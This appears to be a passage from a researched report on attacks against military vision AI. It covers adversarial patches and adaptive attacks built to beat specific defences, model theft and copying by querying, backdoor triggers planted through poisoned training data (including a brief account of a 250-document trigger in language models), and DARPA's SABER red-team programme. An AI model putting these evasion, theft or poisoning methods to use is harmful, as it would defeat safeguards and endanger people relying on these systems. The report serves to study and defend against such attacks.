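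If the software drops objects that it refuses to label, a truck that triggers a refusal escapes just as a missed truck does. The opponent then only has to make the truck look strange, not fool the classifier. The PatchCleanser paper makes this objection to defences that detect an attack but do not recover the right label, since an attacker can force them to abstain every time. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, offer a mathematical guarantee that the defence will raise an alert, which is useful only if someone can respond to it.

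Suppose, with invented numbers, that software gives no label to 5% of civilian vehicles and 90% of military trucks in unusual paint. On a road with 980 civilian vehicles and 20 painted trucks, it leaves 49 civilian vehicles and 18 trucks unlabelled. Discarding all 67 lets 18 of the 20 trucks through. Sending them to an operator or a second sensor is far better, because 27% of them are military, compared with 2% of all traffic. The opponent could respond by putting strange patterns on sheds and wrecks to fill the operator's queue.

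A drone without a radio link cannot ask an operator about a vehicle it doesn't recognise. If it attacks, it endangers civilians in home-made trailers or damaged cars. If it holds fire, a crew may be able to protect its vehicle with a few tins of paint. Holding fire is still the better rule, because the army may find a missed target again, while a mistaken attack could kill civilians. But the army should expect its opponent to exploit the rule.

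### Attacks designed around a defence

In an adaptive attack, the attacker computes the patch against the detector and the defence together, looking for a pattern that lowers the object's score and also escapes the defence's search. For example, a defence called LGS looks for abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, so an attacker can evade it by giving more weight to the smoothness penalty.

Zheng and colleagues easily bypassed LGS and SAC with adaptive attacks. Jedi resisted them better because it looks for irregularity that patches seem to need, and suppressing that irregularity weakened the patch. PAD also resisted them, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a large, complex model inside it that makes the attacker's calculation difficult. This is a weaker reason for confidence. Athalye, one of the turtle's creators, and two colleagues argued in 2018 that such defences give a false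 sense of security, because a better method of calculation may succeed where the first one failed.

A test can therefore show that a defence is weak more easily than that it is strong. If $R(a)$ is the model's accuracy under attack $a$, its true worst-case accuracy satisfies

$$R_{\text{certified}} \;\le\; \min_{\text{all } a} R(a) \;\le\; \min_{\text{tested } a} R(a)$$

for attacks within the bounds of the certificate. Trying more attacks can only lower the figure on the right. A developer who tests a defence against old patches, computed before the defence existed, gets a high figure because nobody has tried to beat it. ARMOR's score fell from 0.62 to 0.48 because of a change in how the attack began, with no change to the defence.

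For one classifier, Saxena and Verma report that 60.0% of signs were certified and 85.7% were labelled correctly when attacked with patches computed for each image. Its accuracy against the worst permitted patch should lie between these figures. Most defences have no certificate, so their accuracy has no guaranteed minimum and could fall further under stronger attacks.

The ARMOR comparison has the same problem. Wang and colleagues computed patches against ARMOR itself, but tested PAD and the other rival defences with a patch computed against the ordinary detector underneath them. The rivals scored only 0.14 to 0.30 in that test, and an attack designed for each of them might have lowered their scores further. ARMOR's lead is therefore probably real, but the rivals' scores are weak evidence of how they would perform against a determined attacker.

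### What GARD delivered

DARPA announced the Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) programme in 2019 to develop broader defences, because existing ones protected only against specific attacks defined in advance.

GARD's most visible products are tools for testing. Armory, which DARPA presented in 2021, is a virtual testbed that runs known attacks against a defence and lets researchers change the scenario to see whether the result still holds. It draws its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside GARD and that the programme developed further. ExecutiveGov (2021) reports that GARD also used APRICOT, a public collection of photographs of printed patches in real surroundings. APRICOT has 1,011 images of 60 patches. Zheng and colleagues assembled a much larger set of 94,000 images, but with patches added digitally.

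According to DefenseScoop (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA said that GARD had also built state-of-the-art defences against physical attacks and digital noise. DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office, which promotes the use of AI across the US military, and planned to wind the project down in the 2024 fiscal year. The tools do not by themselves make the military's models robust, but the office could use Armory to find out which models are, provided that its testers design new attacks for each defence as well as running the known ones.

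## Securing, testing and supervising the whole system

Armory and similar tools test only the model. In use, the model depends on cameras, stored training images, radio links and the people who read its output, and an opponent can attack any of these. A security breach often makes physical deception easier. An army that steals a model can test its camouflage paint on the model itself, and one that tampers with the training images may need only a simple mark on each truck to fool the model.

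### Stolen and copied models

In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a taxonomy of attacks on AI. For models that assign labels, its main categories are evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks. Evasion alters the input to a trained model, for example by painting a truck. Poisoning alters the data or the model during training. Privacy attacks, which in NIST's taxonomy include model theft, extract information about the data or the model.

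Someone who steals a classifier's weights can compute a pattern against that exact classifier. In RAND's digital experiment, this lowered accuracy only ten points further than an attack made without knowledge of the classifier. Patterns on clothing and vehicles often transferred much less well from one model to another, so stolen weights probably help more when disguising a real truck. They also help with disguises that aren't computed. The Russian crews who striped their trucks had to guess how the Hornet's software would respond. With a copy of the software, they could have photographed a truck in ten paint schemes and kept the one with the lowest score.

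An attacker who can't read the weights may still be able to copy the model by querying it. The attacker submits images $x_i$, records the outputs $f(x_i)$, and trains a new network $g$ to give the same outputs:

$$\min_g \sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(g(x_i),\, f(x_i)\big)$$

$L$ measures the difference between the two networks' outputs. Scores give an attacker more information than labels alone, because a picture that scores 0.51 for "truck" shows roughly where the model changes its answer.

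An enemy who captures a drone may still be able to switch it on and show it test pictures, even if encryption hides its classifier's weights. At 30 frames a second, the drone would process about 2.6 million images a day. Nobody can feed even thousands of test pictures to an enemy drone in flight.

### A trigger hidden in the training data

In 2017, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg of New York University planted a backdoor, or hidden trigger, in a classifier of American traffic signs. They added pictures of stop signs with a small sticker to the training data and labelled them as speed-limit signs. Training adjusts a network to match whatever labels it is given, so the network learned to classify stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. It still recognised ordinary stop signs.

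A standard accuracy test would not expose the trigger. If a share $q$ of the test images contain it, the measured accuracy is

$$A = (1-q)\,A_{\text{clean}} + q\,A_{\text{trigger}}$$

Testers who don't know about the sticker have no reason to include it, so $q$ is zero and the test measures only $A_{\text{clean}}$, the accuracy on normal signs.

The military equivalent would be a set of truck pictures with a particular mark and the label "civilian". The mark can be a large, plain shape that a distant camera can still resolve, unlike the fine detail of many computed patterns, because the network has been trained to respond to it. Driving marked trucks past enemy drones would get pictures of them into the opponent's image collection, but an honest person would still label them "truck". The attacker would also have to alter the labels, recruit someone who writes them, or exploit software that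 labels images automatically.

Retraining may not remove the trigger. When Gu and colleagues retrained their network for a different task, the sticker still reduced its accuracy by 25% on average. This is a problem for developers who start with a public model and tune it on their own small collection of military images.

A poisoning attack can work with few examples. ExecutiveGov describes a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and the AI company Anthropic, in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a trigger in a language model of any size. The word "sudo" then made the model produce gibberish. That is very different from making a detector ignore one kind of truck, so the figure of 250 is a poor guide to image models. However, military image collections can be very small. With 24 training photographs per vehicle type, as in TNO's experiment, three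 poisoned pictures would be an eighth of the examples for that type.

### Matching safeguards to the routes

Each route into the system calls for a different safeguard, and each safeguard leaves a gap.

| Route | Main safeguard | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing weights from the developer | Access control and encryption | Theft by someone with permission to read them |
| Copying a model through queries | Limits on queries, and labels without scores | Queries to a captured drone |
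| Poisoning the training data | Records of where data came from, and checks on labels | Data that was false when someone collected it |
| Replacing a model before use | Digital signatures | A poisoned model that the developer signed |
| Capturing a drone | Encrypted storage and keys that erase themselves | A skilled laboratory, or a drone that still runs |
| Any attack that succeeds unnoticed | Monitoring after deployment | Missed vehicles that leave no record |

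In 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and its US and foreign partners issued joint guidance on AI data security. According to ExecutiveGov, the guidance recommends verifying the source of data when it is collected and checking its quality. The guidance also recommends digital signatures. To sign a file, software computes a short code from its contents and uses the developer's private key to create a signature from that code. Changing even one pixel in an image or one weight in a model changes the code, so the signature no longer matches.

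A model with a valid signature can still be compromised, just as a signed ship report can still be false. A developer who unknowingly trains on poisoned images will sign the poisoned model, and every drone will accept it.

Good records limit the damage once someone discovers the poisoning. Pentagon rules that took effect on 8 September 2026 require teams that use AI to write or test software to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Similar records for targeting models would let developers find and withdraw every model trained on a poisoned batch of images.

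Hardware is harder to protect when an army expects to lose it. Ukraine reportedly used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. Suppose that each lost drone has a 1 in 10,000 chance of giving the enemy a readable model. Over 10,000 losses, the chance of at least one such failure is

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^{10{,}000} \approx 63\%$$

If all the drones carry the same model, one failure exposes the whole fleet. Encryption is still worthwhile because it delays the enemy, perhaps until the next retraining. But an army that uses many cheap drones should plan for the enemy to obtain the model eventually.

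Monitoring can reveal sudden changes, such as a drop in average scores or a growing disagreement between sensors. Missed targets are harder to monitor. If a detector flags 50 trucks a day instead of 80, the other 30 may have been repainted or stayed in their garages. People can look for misses by checking a random sample of the images in which the software found nothing. If 0.5% of those images contain a truck, checking 600 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. At ten seconds per image, that takes an hour and 40 minutes.

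### DARPA's red team

DARPA's web page for *SABER*, a programme to test battlefield AI, describes the operational security risks of such systems as largely unknown. The armed forces have established procedures for testing computer networks with red teams, groups that play the enemy, but DARPA says they have no equivalent for deployed AI.

DARPA's 2025 call for proposals, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, explains why laboratory results can mislead. Researchers often start with the model's weights and full control of its input, while a real attacker has to obtain the weights and get a pattern in front of a moving sensor, whatever the weather. DARPA therefore treats the published results as an upper bound on what attacks can do. This is reasonable for a single printed patch but less convincing for an opponent who combines methods, because a laboratory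 test of the patch leaves out the damage that stolen weights or poisoned data could add.

The programme's main idea is to combine methods. *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025), a presentation to bidders by the army officer who manages the programme, lists eight places where an opponent can attack an AI system. Opponents can alter the scene where training data is collected, manipulate the sensors, corrupt the sensor feed, or enter the database. They can also alter the model itself, degrade the data it receives in use, probe it for information, or place a trigger or patch in front of it. Most research on computed camouflage concerns only the patch.

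The red team will use physical objects, attacks computed against AI, computer intrusion and electronic warfare. In one of DARPA's examples, an intruder poisons the training data so that a model performs badly in one environment but still does well on the test range. That model would pass an ordinary acceptance test. The red team is also allowed to break into a vehicle, steal its model's weights and use them to improve an adversarial patch. It is not allowed to just take over the steering, because that would not test the AI.

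The programme has two sets of exercises.

| | Ground vehicle | Drone with rotors |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Drive itself across terrain to a destination | Complete a reconnaissance or strike mission |
| Red team's aim | Lower its average speed | Make more missions fail |
| Likely sensors | Cameras, thermal, satellite navigation, lidar and radar | Camera and thermal |
| Difference for the attacker | Vehicle follows fairly predictable paths | Drone can approach from any direction |

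The ground exercise is less relevant to target recognition than one would expect from its sensors, because slowing a vehicle may only require making its software detect an obstacle. The strike missions are more relevant to the problem of disguised trucks and decoys.

The call for proposals says the red team will receive no passwords or weights in advance. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) says the exercises will compare white-box, grey-box, black-box and hidden-box access. Grey-box means partial knowledge, and hidden-box appears to mean that the attacker can't even query the model. This comparison could be the programme's most useful result, because it would show how much more effective a physical attack becomes after a security breach under realistic conditions.

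DARPA will score the red team with the formula

$$R = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, each scaled between 0 and 1, and the weights $\theta$ sum to 1. A quick, cheap attack that does a lot of damage gets a high score. The target is for the score to be 40% higher in the last experiment of each exercise than in the first.

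Suppose the weights are equal, an attack slows a vehicle from 10 kilometres an hour to 8, and its time $T$ and cost $C$ both count as 0.5. Then $P$ is 0.8 and $R$ is 1.67. If the red team reduces $T$ and $C$ to 0.24 each, $R$ rises to 2.34, which meets the target even though the attack slows the vehicle no more than before. Judging how well the vehicle resists attack therefore requires $P$ as well as the overall score. $1/R$ falls as attacks become more effective, so it measures resistance, although Bastian's presentation calls it a proxy for security risk.

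The contracts are fairly small. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports February 2026 awards of $4.7 million to Lockheed Martin and $3.9 million to BAE Systems. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks and take part in field tests.

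DARPA had planned to start the programme in November 2025. If the 24-month schedule instead began with the February contracts, the ground exercise would run from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. No results had been published by late October 2026. The public may never see them in full, since much of the work is secret and DARPA must approve any publication. The programme doesn't cover building defences, although the red team will share its findings with the teams whose systems it attacks.

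### What the rules require

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 is the main US policy on autonomous weapons. The 2023 version requires realistic tests against adversaries who adapt and use practical countermeasures, and it lists jamming, spoofing and decoys as possible causes of failure. Senior officials must also review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, unless an exemption applies, according to Army Recognition's *US DoD updates Autonomy in Weapons System directive*. The directive sets no minimum success rate against disguises, so each programme must decide how demanding its tests should be.

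The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The memorandum aims to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", according to the Office of Senator Ruben Gallego, and Gallego warned that a revision could shorten testing. Adevărul's *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, a Romanian summary of a Washington Post report, describes the revision as still under way after United Nations talks that began in early September. The 2023 version seems to have remained in force past the deadline.

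The rules also depend on what counts as a weapon. The Minab case suggests that software that finds and recommends targets for people to strike can do as much harm as a drone's classifier. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that treating this chain of software as a weapon system would require a new definition. Without one, an army could test a drone thoroughly under the directive but give less scrutiny to the software that sends it targets.

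Pentagon AI projects do not always follow the department's existing guidelines. In October 2026, the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, published a review of ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that three of the ten officials surveyed did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, which encourage verification and real-time monitoring. Some projects were at an early stage, and ten is too few to estimate how common these problems are across all 300. But the office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its ten posts as of February, so the problems are unlikely to be limited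 to these ten projects.

The British Ministry of Defence's directive on dependable AI, JSP 936, has required teams since November 2024 to manage the risks of an AI system, including security risks, throughout its life. A voluntary British code on the cyber security of AI, published in January 2025, calls for security testing before release. NATO's principles, adopted in 2021, commit members to testing the safety, security and robustness of AI across its life cycle, through NATO or national procedures. None of these documents sets a common pass mark for resisting patterns, decoys or false signals, so two allies could each call a classifier "tested" after very different trials.

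An international treaty is unlikely to require reliability or human supervision soon. According to Adevărul, the US and Russia secured the removal of several provisions from the draft text discussed at UN talks in Geneva. One would have required autonomous weapons to work predictably and reliably. Another would have required a person to verify targets identified by AI before a strike.

### What a person can catch

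Human review works best when the reviewer has information that the deception has not altered, so its value varies from one deception to another.

| Deception | What a reviewer can do |
|---|---|
| Computed patch or striped paint | Recognise the vehicle, if the software or the reviewer finds it at all |
| Dummy vehicle or gun crew | Notice stiff figures or missing tracks with a close, clear view |
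| False thermal or radar signature | Compare it with an ordinary image, if there is one |
| False position | Compare landmarks in the picture with a map |
| Civilian disguise or hidden cargo | Very little without other intelligence |
| Hidden trigger | See the mark, but probably not know what it does |

A reviewer's ability to catch errors depends as much on what the screen shows as on eyesight. A reviewer who sees only the software's detections can't spot what it missed, and can't catch a false position without a map. Reviewers would benefit more from seeing the original image, its date and at least one independent source than from a more precise confidence score.

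Faster software tends to leave less time for such checks. In a 2025 US Air Force experiment, AI systems produced battle plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes, according to DVIDS's *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*. Assessors judged 97% of the best system's plans viable, compared with 48% of the human plans. These results concern planning, however, and even a viable plan wastes a weapon if its target is a decoy.

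The army could use the time saved to check the targets or to strike more of them. An officer at the African Lion exercise told CBS News that systems already exist that can save still more time by deciding when to fire without a person. With a single drone, flight time limits how much an operator can check. A drone flying at 25 metres per second covers the last 500 metres in 20 seconds. In that time, an operator can abandon an obviously wrong target but can't investigate whether a covered lorry contains ammunition or flour.

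SABER may provide some evidence on how much reviewers help. DARPA says it will judge the red team partly by its effect on the decisions of a human "on the loop", who supervises the system and can intervene. An attack that fools the detector but not the supervisor should therefore count for less.

### When the link is cut

An opponent can prevent human review by jamming the drone's radio link. In the drone exercise that Bastian's presentation describes, electronic warfare cuts or hijacks human control, the drone's AI continues the mission, and the red team then manipulates the AI's inputs.

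Jamming can make a mediocre disguise much more effective. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a dummy truck fools the software 60% of the time and that an operator rejects 80% of those mistakes. While the link works, the drone attacks the dummy 12% of the time (0.6 × 0.2). If jamming cuts the link and the drone then selects its own targets, it attacks the same dummy 60% of the time, which is five times as often.

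An army has to decide before launch what a drone should do if it loses contact. A drone that turns back is safe from jamming combined with deception, but the opponent can then stop it with a jammer alone. A drone that continues only against a target a person has already approved keeps some of the benefit of human review. However, the approval covers only that vehicle, and the tracking software may switch to another if smoke or a bridge hides the target for a few seconds. It is safer for the drone to break off when it loses the track, even though some real targets will escape. A drone that is allowed to choose a new target after losing contact is the hardest to stop by jamming, but nobody can check whether the new target is a dummy or a school bus.
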